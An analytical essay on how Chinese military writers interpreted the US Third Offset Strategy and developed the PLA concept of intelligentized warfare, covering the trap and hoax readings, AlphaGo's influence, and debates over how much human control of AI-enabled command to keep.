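# Chinese responses to the US Third Offset Strategy and the idea of intelligentized warfare

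## What the Third Offset was, and where the PLA stood in 2014

The Third Offset Strategy was an American plan to restore a military lead over China and Russia, chiefly through autonomous systems, artificial intelligence (AI) and closer teaming of people with machines. The US Department of Defense announced it in November 2014 and wound it down as a separate initiative in 2017 and 2018. Officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, followed the plan closely. Over the same years they developed their own account of AI in war, called intelligentized warfare (智能化). By 2014 the PLA had already been modernizing for some two decades in response to an earlier American offset, so the Chinese idea was not simply a reply to the new plan. Much of what alarmed the Pentagon came out of that earlier modernization.

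### What an offset is

An offset strategy is a plan to cancel a rival's military advantage by developing a different strength, usually technological, that the rival cannot soon match. For example, a country that cannot afford as many tanks as its rival looks for a way to make those tanks less effective.

An offset strategy depends on the rival being unable to follow. If the rival can copy the new weapon within a few years at a price it can afford, both sides will have it and the old disadvantage will return. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, applies this condition to China, writing that the United States would have to invest where it excelled and the Chinese "did not, and could not." A rival who can follow only at ruinous expense also more or less meets the condition. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argued in 1972 that American modernization could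 raise Soviet costs as Moscow tried to keep pace.

In January 2015, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who became the Third Offset's main advocate, gave the official version of its history in his remarks in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015). In 1953 President Eisenhower estimated that NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet divisions. Neither the United States nor Europe, which was still rebuilding, could afford that many, so Eisenhower chose to rely on nuclear weapons, in which the United States had a large lead, and to keep fewer soldiers. That worked until the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear arsenal. By the 1970s the threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons was no longer credible.

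In the second offset, from the mid-1970s, the United States pursued conventional weapons that rarely missed. Soviet forces planned to attack in successive waves, and NATO needed a way to hit the later waves far behind the front without using nuclear weapons. The Assault Breaker programme linked airborne sensors to missiles that scattered anti-tank munitions over a wide area, and the Soviet military watched its successful test in New Mexico in 1982. Hasik recounts that two years later the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, concluded that such weapons could be almost as effective on the battlefield as nuclear ones. These weapons and stealth aircraft were the beginnings of what American officers call a battle network, in which sensors, command posts and weapons are connected so that one part of the force can strike what another part sees.

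This history simplifies what happened. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody in Eisenhower's time spoke of a "first offset", and that Work's circle later used the sequence to promote a policy inside the Pentagon. It also notes that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either offset, so nobody can show that they would have worked against their intended enemy. By 2014, the weapons behind both offsets, nuclear weapons and, increasingly, smart weapons, were spreading around the world (Breaking Defense, 2014).

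### Hagel's announcement and Work's machines

On 15 November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative. In a speech in California the same day, he said he expected the initiative to grow into a third offset strategy. In the memo, quoted in the Foreign Policy Association's *Hagel, Pentagon say U.S. falling behind in warfare technology*, he warned that American dominance "in key warfighting domains is eroding." He ordered a new long-range research programme, more wargaming, new operational concepts, and changes to leadership training and business practices.

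According to AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), Hagel's speech singled out robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing. The list did not include AI by name. Hagel also conceded that the Pentagon no longer had exclusive access to the most advanced technology and could no longer steer its development as it once had.

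Work supplied most of the ideas. Before returning to the Pentagon in May 2014, he had co-written a report on preparing for war "in the Robotic Age", and he took the word "offset" from a talk by Paul Kaminski, an engineer of the stealth programme. Gentile and colleagues report that a Defense Science Board study then persuaded him that autonomy would be a key component of any new offset, perhaps the most important one. Work told an audience in November 2015 that every member of the study believed AI had reached an inflection point, but none could prove it, according to the Department of Defense transcript *Reagan Defense Forum*.

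By then Work had a formula with five parts:

- Learning machines would handle threats too fast for people, such as cyber attacks, jamming or missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound.
- Human-machine collaboration would use computers to help commanders and pilots decide better and sooner. Work's illustration was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers.
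- Assisted human operations meant wearable electronics and combat software for the individual soldier.
- Human-machine combat teaming paired crewed vehicles and aircraft with uncrewed ones.
- Autonomous weapons completed the set.

The gain was supposed to come from connecting all five on one network that kept learning. Work called this the reconnaissance-strike complex of the 21st century, borrowing the Soviet term for the systems that had worried Ogarkov.

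Work acknowledged that this offset would differ from its predecessors. In the January 2015 speech he named several competitors instead of one, and said that the important technologies now came from commercial firms rather than military laboratories. He also expected any lead to be short, so the Pentagon would have to keep renewing it, with some projects for the next five years and others for the 2020s and 2030s. In November he said the advantage would not last 40 years. In *Pentagon Wants Artificial Intelligence to Defeat Enemy Networks* (2016) he described "a world of fast-followers", which already cast doubt on whether AI could provide the lasting lead that an offset depends on.

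The plan's advocates also disagreed about what it was. Some, and sometimes Work, said the particular technology hardly mattered as long as it came with new ways of fighting. Hasik doubts this, noting that Work's April 2016 speech in Brussels was almost entirely about autonomy and AI. Bitzinger (2016), in *Third Offset Strategy and Chinese A2/AD Capabilities*, wondered how much of the plan was existing programmes under a new name. Chinese readers could therefore disagree widely about what the Americans were trying to do.

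### The weapons that prompted it

There was less doubt about the problem, which American planners call anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD. The term covers missiles, submarines, air defences and similar weapons that keep an enemy's forces out of a region or make it dangerous for them to operate there. In the usage Bitzinger adopts, "anti-access" means stopping American forces from using fixed bases in the region, and "area denial" means restricting the movement of ships once they arrive.

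China had spent about fifteen years acquiring the means for both. Bitzinger lists nearly three dozen modern diesel-electric submarines, anti-ship cruise missiles, sea mines, Russian-made S-300 air defence missiles and the DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile. Longer-range missiles put American and allied bases on Okinawa and Guam at risk. Geography added to China's advantage, since most of these forces were on or near its own coast, while American ships needed up to three weeks to reach the South China Sea from the US West Coast.

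A missile of this kind is of little use without data on the ship's location, so the Pentagon worried about Chinese battle networks as much as about Chinese missiles. China had improved its satellites, drones, secure datalinks and digital command systems alongside its weapons, and was also working on ways to attack American satellites and computer networks. Robert Work described A2/AD as shorthand for a fight between two networks, each able to detect most of what was on the battlefield and hit most of what it detected. The military case for putting AI into the network was that if both sides have guided weapons, the side that understands the situation and decides faster should win.

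Russia was a target from the start. It had annexed Crimea in early 2014, and Work followed the fighting in eastern Ukraine closely. Nextgov's *Pentagon wants to go all-in on automation* (2015) reports his account of Ukrainian commanders coming under artillery fire within minutes of using a radio. But he thought China was probably the more enduring challenge, and Bitzinger judged that the strategy was, at least implicitly, primarily about China. Work and others complained to Gentile and colleagues that the Obama White House would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary.

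### The PLA in 2014

When Work studied Chinese and Russian military strength in the summer and autumn of 2014, he started from the premise that both countries had reached parity in the technologies of the second offset, such as precision-guided munitions. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, describes a much weaker Chinese military. Two years after Hagel's speech, China was still completing its transition to second-offset technologies and building up Beidou, its satellite navigation system. Its J-20 stealth aircraft had only just reached low-rate production, and older types such as the J-8 dominated the air force.

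The two accounts differ in scope. An American planner thinking about Taiwan would look at the PLA's modern missiles and sensors, which were enough to threaten American forces near the Chinese coast, while a Chinese officer responsible for equipping the whole force would see how much of it lagged behind. According to VOA, Hagel told an industry audience in September 2014 that the United States still had a decisive technological edge over any potential adversary, though he would not promise that it would last.

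In Chinese terms, the PLA was working through two overlapping stages of modernization. Mechanization, still unfinished, meant giving units modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化), also under way, meant preparing for informatized warfare, the PLA's term for war decided by sensors, networks and the control of information. The timetable for these stages did not come from the Third Offset. Wood gives 2020 as the PLA's target date for completing both, with a further milestone in 2049.

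The PLA's drive to modernize came in large part from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with armoured formations on the Soviet model, and a US-led coalition defeated it within six weeks with light losses. Later research, which Gentile and colleagues summarize, attributes much of the victory to Iraqi weakness and coalition logistics. The defeat was still a clear warning to the PLA, whose own equipment and organization owed much to Soviet designs. In 1993 China's leaders told the PLA to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions, and in 2004 they changed this to "informatized" conditions. Wood describes the PLA's 2020 goal as depending on the technology to face precision warfare of the kind seen in 1991. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and it studies American campaigns to make up for the experience it lacks, a habit that an essay from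 the Hoover Institution describes as "learning without fighting".

Catching up with the US military in every area would take the PLA decades, so since the 1990s it has also sought "assassin's mace" weapons (杀手锏), which strike where a stronger opponent is vulnerable. The American military's vulnerable points include aircraft carriers, a small number of large bases, and satellites. Wood counts anti-ship ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and advanced air defences as assassin's mace weapons, so the Chinese term covers much of what Americans call A2/AD. This approach looks a good deal like an offset strategy as defined above, because China did not try to match the US Navy carrier for carrier. In 2014 the Pentagon set out to counter it with an offset strategy of its own.

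The Hoover Institution essay traces Chinese state support for AI-related research to the late 1980s, under a national science programme called the 863 Plan.

### How much a Chinese military text proves

Outsiders know Chinese thinking on these subjects mostly through published writing, which varies widely in authority. Leaders' speeches and defence white papers state policy. The 2015 white paper *China's Military Strategy* described a worldwide trend towards long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned weapons. In October 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization, giving official standing to an idea that mainly researchers had discussed until then. Commentaries from departments of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, carry almost as much authority.

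The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's leading research institute. Its books, including successive editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*, are authoritative guides to PLA thinking about war, and officers study them. But they are not orders, and the PLA keeps its binding operational regulations secret. A chapter on a future form of combat is not evidence that any unit trains for it.

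*PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, runs a page called "Military Forum" where officers and academics discuss future wars. An article there shows that the editors consider an idea fit for debate, but the high command may not have adopted it. Contributors also disagree with one another.

Specialist journals need similar care, since authors write from the perspective of their institutions. Among the early Chinese articles on the Third Offset that Wood collected, one was by researchers at a state aerospace company. It appeared in an electronic warfare journal and traced the strategy's core back to electronic warfare. Another appeared in the journal of an institute under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

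## How Chinese strategists read the Third Offset, and what it changed

Chinese military writers began commenting on the Third Offset almost as soon as Hagel announced it. Over the next two years, think tanks and universities set up research projects on the plan, and newspapers and journals published hundreds of papers. In *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (2017), Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel and former director at the Academy of Military Science, found that the analysts disagreed widely about what the Americans wanted. Some saw a trap to drag China and Russia into a military competition that favoured the United States. Others saw a hoax to hide American weakness. Still others took the plan more or less at face value, as a competitive strategy to strengthen America's technological lead and protect the country and its allies.

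Fan wrote in English for a University of California project that had US Army funding, so the brief was partly a message to Americans about how China might respond. Fan does not name the analysts or give the number who held each opinion. Other sources name some, but few of these writers fit neatly into one category.

### Trap, hoax or competitive strategy

Read as a trap, the Third Offset would draw a rival into spending heavily in fields where the United States has a lasting advantage and the rival is weakest. China's leaders put economic development first, and this spending would take money away from it. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy of international relations, came close to this view in early 2015. Wood reports that Ye called the Defense Innovation Initiative part of "Cold War thinking" and harmful to international relations. But a writer could make this complaint about American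 motives without believing that the Pentagon meant to exhaust China.

Those who suspected a hoax could point to the Pentagon's money troubles. Hagel had warned that sequestration, a set of automatic spending cuts, might take nearly $1 trillion out of the defence budget over ten years. A military facing such cuts has a reason to talk up weapons it does not yet have, since the talk alone may deter a rival. Fan stated this motive explicitly in a longer version of the brief, a chapter in Cheung and Mahnken's *The Gathering Pacific Storm* (2018), where the supposed hoax also serves to "enhance its deterrence". The same chapter puts Congress's 2015 allotment for the Defense Innovation Initiative at $0.4 billion. The whole defence budget that year was about $580 billion.

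Hu Xin raised the doubt early, in a 2014 article for the magazine *Modern Military* titled "Hope or Fantasy". The title suggests scepticism about whether the plan would work, a milder criticism than calling it a deception. The state aerospace researchers who traced the strategy back to electronic warfare also saw it as a response to weakness. They wrote that Russian jamming of Ukrainian GPS had alarmed the Americans, who hoped to make up for their weakness in this area with more intelligent systems. But the researchers regarded both the weakness and the remedy as real.

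Wang Peng and Shao Dan, two air force professors, treated the plan as a genuine policy from the start. In November 2014 they described it as an expansion of what the United States was already doing about China, and questioned whether it could succeed. They thought it would cost so much that it needed broad support within the US government, and that technology now spread so easily that any lead would be hard to keep. Robert Work shared their worry about keeping a lead. Li Jian and Lü Dehong, writing in *World Military Review* in 2015, also took the plan seriously but were more critical of its purpose, calling it a competition strategy "to seek military monopoly".

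Fan thought the plan most likely came from American anxiety about relative economic decline, a changing world order, a more confident China and a more assertive Russia. In Fan's account, Washington wanted to deter both countries from challenging its position. Tang Xiaohua and Dan Shijun, also writing in that issue of *World Military Review*, used the phrase "strategic anxiety" in their title.

The trap and the competitive strategy are more alike than Fan's list suggests. In the introduction to *The Gathering Pacific Storm*, Tai Ming Cheung defines an offset strategy as one type of peacetime competitive strategy. In the next chapter, Thomas Mahnken explains that such strategies often work by imposing costs on a rival. For example, American leaders chose to reveal the existence of stealth aircraft partly so that the Soviet Union would spend time and money countering them. American strategists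 write openly about the kind of scheme that some Chinese analysts suspected. The remaining dispute is whether the United States meant the Third Offset to impose such costs on China, or whether they would be a side effect of the United States looking after its own defence.

### The Soviet precedent

Chinese authors who warn of a trap have the last decade of the Cold War in mind. The reasoning appears in full in a later study by two Chinese scholars, Xu Ruojie and Wang Siyu (2024), in *竞争性战略对大国军事安全竞争的引导与塑造*, on how competitive strategies steer military rivalry between great powers. They call the Reagan administration's approach to the Soviet Union a typical "strategic trap" (战略陷阱), and divide it into four steps:

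1. Impose competition, by threatening something the rival cares about so that it has to respond.
2. Draw the rival into a field where it is weak and the effort is expensive.
3. Build a lead there that the rival cannot match.
4. Keep up the pressure until the rival changes its behaviour or runs out of resources.

Choosing the field is the hard part, because the rival must care about it enough to keep following but not so much that it would go to war over it.

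In Xu and Wang's account, the Pentagon chose the second offset's technologies because the Soviet Union lagged in computing and electronics. The Soviet military took these technologies seriously enough to reorganize its own research around them. Many of the American capabilities were still immature in the 1980s, so Washington kept signaling an advantage it did not fully have. Xu and Wang's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against nuclear missiles that Reagan proposed in 1983. On this account, an analyst could suspect that a US program was both exaggerated and meant to lure rivals into pursuing the same technology.

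Export controls made the competition even more expensive for the Soviet Union, which could not buy Western machine tools and microelectronics and had to develop its own. Xu and Wang write that military industry absorbed 15 to 25 percent of Soviet national product, and that about 40 percent of industrial production went to military purposes in the 1980s. Secrecy kept most of the resulting technology out of the civilian economy.

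Xu and Wang reject the claim that Reagan's strategy broke the Soviet Union, because reliable figures for Soviet military spending and output are still unavailable. They nevertheless conclude that the United States weakened its rival and indirectly caused its collapse. One of their estimates, that refused export licences cost the Soviet Union $500 million to $1 billion a year, comes from a popular book by Peter Schweizer, which they acknowledge critics have found exaggerated.

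Even if the trap worked as described, it was less likely to hurt China than the Soviet Union. Fan put China's defence budget at 1.25 to 1.5 percent of GDP, compared with 3.5 percent in the United States. Official Chinese budgets leave out some military spending, but China still spent a far smaller share of its GDP on defence than the Soviet Union had. AI also has many civilian customers, whereas much of the technology the Soviet armed forces bought had no other buyer. If China overspent on AI to keep up with the Pentagon, much of the investment would still be useful to its economy.

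### Fan's comparison with the Cold War

Fan accepted that the first two offsets had achieved what the United States wanted, but doubted that the third would. The brief lists six differences between the two periods. One figure in the table, the relative size of the Soviet economy, comes from the longer chapter.

| | Cold War | Mid-2010s |
|---|---|---|
| World order | Two blocs in a life-or-death struggle | Several rising powers and more cooperation, with the United States still first |
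| Threats to the United States | One clear threat, the Soviet Union | Many uncertain ones, including cyber attacks and non-state groups |
| Target of the offset | The Soviet Union | China and Russia, as partners or at most potential adversaries |
| Economy | US growth of about 4% a year and 34.4% of world GDP; Soviet economy half the size of the American | US share down to 23.4%; China's economy about two-thirds the size of the American, Russia's one-eighth |
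| Science and technology | The two rivals roughly level | China well behind in more than 20 of 33 industrial sectors |
| Political aims | Both superpowers sought world domination | The United States wants to keep its lead; China wants moderate prosperity by 2021 and a strong, modern country by 2049; Russia wants to be a great power again |

On balance, Fan thought the United States was applying the same strategy in quite different circumstances and might get a different result. The 2018 chapter adds that the strategy could turn a cooperative partner into a real adversary.

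The comparison only partly supports this conclusion. The economic figures count against the plan, since the United States had less of an advantage in resources over China than it had over the Soviet Union. But the technological figures count in its favour, since Fan put China 20 to 30 years behind the United States in semiconductors, system software, commercial aircraft and some other core technologies. If that was right, and if the Soviet Union had been level with the United States in technology, a technological competition suited the Americans better in 2017 than in 1977.

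Both assumptions are doubtful. Fan's source for the Chinese lag was an article on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. Xu and Wang reject the idea that the superpowers were level, because their account depends on an American lead in advanced technology.

Fan expected China to avoid repeating the Soviet Union's mistakes. It would use asymmetric methods rather than compete tit for tat, developing the technologies it needed most at a pace that suited its economy and the threats it faced. The likely priorities were aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare, and Fan wrote that investing in them would narrow the gap between the two militaries. Most of these also appear in Fan's account of what the Pentagon was pursuing, so Fan is clearer about how much and how fast China would spend than about how its choice of weapons would differ.

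Cheung describes a similar official line, which was to wait and see while continuing to develop asymmetric capabilities. Fan's list of Chinese priorities does not include AI, although within a year Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization.

### Did the plan turn the PLA towards AI?

Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, writes in the essay for the Hoover Institution that China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the priority the PLA gave to innovation under Xi, and that American concepts "evidently intensified" Chinese modernization. There is good evidence that these concepts influenced Chinese writing. In an earlier article for The Strategy Bridge, *数字化* ("digitalization"), Kania argues that the PLA's early thinking on AI drew on close study of American initiatives. Kania's example is a *PLA Daily* article of 28 January 2016, in which Pang Hongliang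 declared that a military revolution of intelligentization was dawning. The uses that Chinese officers foresaw, which included help with command decisions, intelligent unmanned platforms and ways to extend human stamina and skill, also resemble Work's list.

Some authors used the American plan to argue for Chinese action. In *用智能化应对网络空间战*, an opinion piece on using intelligentization to respond to cyber warfare, Li Minghai called the US military the front-runner in intelligentized war. Li described the Third Offset as an attempt to build AI into American battle networks and set the rules for winning the next war. Li therefore argued that the Chinese military should pursue AI and other disruptive technologies and aim to "overtake on the curve" (弯道超车), which means passing a leader when technology changes direction instead of following on the same path.

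But a Chinese officer could study the Third Offset for years without concluding that it was mainly about AI. Fan's 2018 chapter barely mentions AI, listing it between computers and 3D printing among other innovations. Much of the chapter is about a global surveillance and strike network, an idea from a 2014 report by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Fan treats some of the report's proposals as settled American policy. So the hundreds of Chinese papers on the Third Offset are not all evidence that it taught the PLA about military AI.

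PLA strategists saw a much more vivid case for AI in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese game of strategy. They took the result as proof that a machine could handle analysis as complex as that needed in war, perhaps better than a person could. By early April, the journal *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop, one of several high-level sessions, on the match and its lessons for military command. AlphaGo went on to defeat the world champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 (Kania, *AlphaGo and Beyond*, 2017).

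AlphaGo also influenced sources more authoritative than newspaper commentary. In August 2016 the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, writing in the party journal *Qiushi*, called for AI in the PLA's joint command system and cited AlphaGo's victory as a demonstration of what AI could do. No comparable official text credits the Third Offset.

The process began before AlphaGo beat Lee. Pang's article came out about six weeks before the match, and in December 2015 *People's Daily* had featured Liu Zhong, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, for work on an "external brain" for military command. The victory probably did more to persuade senior officers and focus attention on command decisions than to introduce the idea.

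The PLA's informatization programme was leading in the same direction. In a 2015 article, Major General Wang Kebin, head of the General Staff's informatization department, described China's military "information revolution" as passing through three stages: digitalization, networking and now intelligentization. A force that has spent years connecting its sensors and command posts ends up with more data than people can process, so AI was a natural next investment. The article appeared after Hagel's speech, so some American influence is possible, but Wang presented intelligentization as a continuation of work the PLA had begun long before.

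American influence also came from outside the Third Offset. PLA authors closely analysed Deep Green, a project that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had pursued since the mid-2000s to help commanders predict how a battle might develop. In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI policy and research, and Kania thinks that these early steps towards an American strategy added to Beijing's fear of falling behind. The reports may have influenced the national AI plan that China released in July 2017, but the Chinese government had already begun to promote AI, issuing a three-year plan for the technology in May 2016.

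The PLA's ability to act on American ideas about AI depended largely on China's commercial AI boom. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had the data needed to train AI systems, and by late 2016 Chinese researchers were publishing more AI papers than Americans. The government was also promoting military-civil fusion, a national policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. In early 2017 it set up a commission under Xi to direct the policy.

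Shared technology could also have led the two militaries to similar ideas independently. The Strategy Bridge's *From the Third U.S. Offset to China’s First Offset* argues that when both countries pursue the same technologies, innovations may appear simultaneously and spread almost immediately. Similar lists of military uses for AI are therefore weak evidence of copying.

Most of the evidence for the Third Offset's influence concerns what Chinese officers read and wrote. Showing that it changed what the PLA did would require a budget decision, an order or a new organization that could be traced to it. The Central Military Commission's science and technology body did take charge of a plan for "frontier innovation", and the commission's equipment department created a group of AI experts, but no public document links either step to the Third Offset. Cheung notes that official Chinese texts do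 not discuss whether the country's military programmes are responses to the United States. This omission proves little either way, since Beijing has diplomatic reasons not to describe its programmes as a reaction to Washington.

The PLA would very probably have turned to AI without the Third Offset. It already had the informatization programme, Chinese companies were supplying the technology, and AlphaGo would still have impressed its generals. The US strategy probably sped this up somewhat by giving Chinese advocates of military AI a rival programme to cite.

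Those advocates still had to answer the suspicion of a trap. If the United States had a lasting lead in AI, following it would repeat the Soviet mistake. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, thought another country could still take the lead in AI, and called the field a "rare strategic opportunity" for China to leap ahead. In March 2017 he warned that whoever did not disrupt would be disrupted.

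## What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

Liu and other PLA thinkers expected AI to become as central to war as information technology is now. They call this next form of war "intelligentized warfare". Kania (2017) chose that translation in *Battlefield Singularity* to match "informatized", while other translators write "intelligent warfare". Few Chinese authors define the term. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles for the American research organization CNA in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* and found no agreed definition. One definition they found was the extensive use of AI across the military to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence".

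The word "replace" marks the difference from informatized warfare, in which networks carry information to people, who decide how to use it. For example, an aircraft detects a ship, a datalink passes the position to headquarters, and an officer picks the weapon. In intelligentized warfare, software would take over some of the officer's work, such as identifying the ship, predicting its next move and choosing the weapon. The software would still need the aircraft and the datalink, so intelligentized warfare depends on informatized warfare.

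PLA writers expect militaries to use AI in command, intelligence, logistics and training as well as in weapons, so buying thousands of drones that find their own targets would not be enough to fight in the way they describe. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a *PLA Daily* commentary on racing ahead in intelligentization, Zhang Xicheng (2026) calls advanced machines without shared data or trained people "technological ornaments" (科技摆件).

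Military intelligentization (军事智能化) is a broader term than intelligentized warfare. It covers every military use of AI, including those far from any battle. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that writers often use the two terms together and sometimes blur the distinction between them. The adjective 智能化 can also mean "smart", so an "intelligentized" vehicle in a Chinese headline may be an ordinary vehicle with some AI in it.

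### From digital equipment to an "intelligent military system"

Kania judged in 2017 that the PLA had achieved digitalization, the first of Wang Kebin's three stages, by putting information technology into its weapons and other systems. Kania saw gradual progress on the second stage, networking, mainly in the PLA's command and surveillance systems.

Wang treated intelligentization as the last part of informatization, while other Chinese texts make it a separate stage that follows mechanization and informatization. If Wang is right, the PLA can reach it by continuing its current modernization, but a separate stage might require a different kind of force. Official policy does not settle the question. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) notes that the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.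 Bresnick also thinks the PLA keeps its definitions vague on purpose.

Xi Jinping endorsed military intelligentization in October 2017, in a speech to the Communist Party's five-yearly congress. The government's 2019 defence white paper then placed the idea in a theory of how war changes. In the official English version, war "is evolving in form towards informationized warfare, and intelligent warfare is on the horizon."

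Dahm (2020), a retired US Navy intelligence officer, objected to this translation in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*. He read the Chinese as describing an evolution within informatized warfare, but the grammar does not clearly support him. Literally, the form of war is "accelerating its evolution towards informatized war", which is close to the official English. The second half of the sentence differs more, because 初现端倪 means that the first signs of intelligentized war have already appeared, whereas "on the horizon" implies that it has yet to arrive. *军规先于算法* (2026), an October commentary in *PLA Daily* on putting military rules before algorithms, still used the same phrase after seven years of rapid progress in AI.

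On 30 July 2026 Xi went further, calling at a Politburo study session for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and for the PLA to build an intelligentized military system step by step, according to Xinhua (2026). *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) gives the usual English translation, "intelligent military system". The Chinese word for "system", 体系, normally refers to a whole network of forces and equipment. The defence ministry had used similar words in November 2020 to describe a worldwide trend, but Xi used them to give an instruction. In the same sentence he told the PLA to keep developing its information networks, so the earlier stage was evidently still unfinished.

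### The battlefield singularity

Kania wrote *Battlefield Singularity* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, shortly after Xi's 2017 speech. The report draws on openly available Chinese sources, including government plans, press reports, journal articles and patents. Kania acknowledged that these sources would not cover secret research and could not show how well the reported systems worked.

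The report found that China was researching AI for unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, wargames and training, information warfare, and support for commanders. The PLA seemed more interested than the Pentagon in simulation and command decisions. Kania also saw a change in strategy, as the PLA could now not only look for weak points in American forces but also try to innovate first in AI, where the United States did not yet have a decisive lead.

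Senior PLA officers tended to centralize decisions, and some used modern communications to bypass the headquarters below them and direct small units themselves. Kania left open whether such officers would welcome machines that reduced their dependence on subordinates or refuse to let software decide anything important.

Some PLA thinkers expected AI to speed up combat until the human mind could no longer keep pace, a point they called a "singularity" (奇点). Commanders would keep ultimate authority but could not take part in every decision.

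Suppose thirty drones are ninety seconds from an airfield, and a commander must decide which to shoot at and with what. With a human in the loop, software tracks the drones and recommends an interceptor for each, but nothing fires until the commander approves. If each approval takes six seconds, the commander can approve shots at only fifteen drones before the rest arrive.

With a human on the loop, the commander decides beforehand which area to defend, what counts as a target, and how many missiles to keep in reserve. The software then fires, say, once a second, while the commander watches and can stop it. At that rate it fires at all thirty drones in half a minute. But if it mistakes a returning friendly aircraft for a drone, it launches a missile after one second, and the commander still needs six seconds to notice and understand the error.

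The singularity argument has force here because the commander can halt later shots but not that one, and slowing the software enough to allow a veto would let drones through. If the enemy has dropped human approval, keeping it becomes an even greater disadvantage. The argument is strongest in air and missile defence, where, as Kania points out, militaries have already automated a great deal. It is weaker for slower decisions, such as whether to attack an airbase the next day. More radically, AI could also speed up the planning of a whole campaign until people could not follow it.

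Kania cautioned that the PLA had no "coherent, consensus set of ideas" about AI in war, and that its officers probably disagreed about taking people out of the loop. Kania still thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to do so, partly because PLA authors had written so little about the legal and ethical problems.

### Paralysing the enemy's system

Dahm saw less of a break with the past. The PLA already planned for what it calls system-of-systems confrontation, a fight between networks of forces that one side wins by paralysing the other's network. In his account, the PLA would first disrupt the enemy's information networks with missiles, jamming and cyber attacks, then destroy the isolated units with long-range weapons.

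Dahm thought American writers on military AI concentrated on the second step, where autonomous weapons do the killing, while Chinese writers cared more about the first. A modern military network has too many sensors, links and command posts for people to analyse during a battle. An attacker could use AI to find the few that matter most, and a defender could use it to repair or reroute the network. The advantage would go to the side that adapted its network faster.

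His evidence came largely from the *PLA Daily*. In January 2020 its contributors proposed four "patterns of operations" for intelligentized war:

- In autonomous swarm attrition warfare (自主集群消耗战), large numbers of unmanned craft coordinate their attacks and overwhelm the defences.
- In autonomous dormant assault warfare (自主潜伏突袭战), machines lie in wait near an important target until someone activates them.
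- In autonomous cross-domain mobile warfare (自主跨域机动战), a highly mobile autonomous force strikes on a large scale and over long distances. Dahm suspected that the idea came from the US Army.
- The authors named autonomous cognitive control warfare (自主认知控制战) without explaining it. Dahm connected it with other Chinese articles about deciding faster than the enemy.

These patterns only partly support Dahm's reading. A machine hidden beside a command centre could help paralyse a network, but a swarm that wears down defences works by attrition, which system-of-systems confrontation was meant to avoid. Dahm makes a good case that the PLA kept the same aims, but a weaker case that it expected to use the same methods.

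Dahm also argued that PLA units would not be helpless without orders from the centre. He said Chinese planners try to build the commander's decisions into the campaign plan and the design of the system so that forces can carry on when communications fail. The airfield commander who sets the rules before the drones arrive similarly makes decisions in advance.

### How much control people keep

Most writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's CNA survey of 52 articles wanted people to stay in command. The articles date from October 2017 to December 2020, and 69 percent came from the *PLA Daily*. Thirty-four discussed people and machines working together. Some writers invoked the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Others argued that machines lack the cunning and flexibility that let weaker armies beat stronger ones, as the PLA believes it did in its early history.

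A minority thought machines would eventually take over command. Li Minghai pointed to AlphaGo and predicted that neural networks would take people "out of the loop". The majority thought people would stay in command but disagreed about what that required. One author wanted commanders at every level to make decisions personally, and warned that fully autonomous machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others wanted people to assign missions and targets, and weapons to handle the reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment.

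These were mostly newspaper commentaries, and some were unreliable on technology. One repeated a claim, attributed to unnamed media, that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender.

The majority view has since appeared regularly in the *PLA Daily*. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword. Articles that explicitly reserved the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same years, articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. Statements reserving the decision for humans have therefore increased about as fast as coverage of AI, and perhaps slightly faster.

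By 2026, though, *PLA Daily* contributors were applying "final authority" to quite different arrangements. In *把握军事智能体建设规律*, an August article on building military AI agents, Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao (2026) recommended a human in the loop with intelligent support. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November article on how combat systems become intelligentized, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) expected human control to loosen, with people moving from approving each step to supervising. People might eventually leave the loop altogether, designing the rules and acting as final arbiters.

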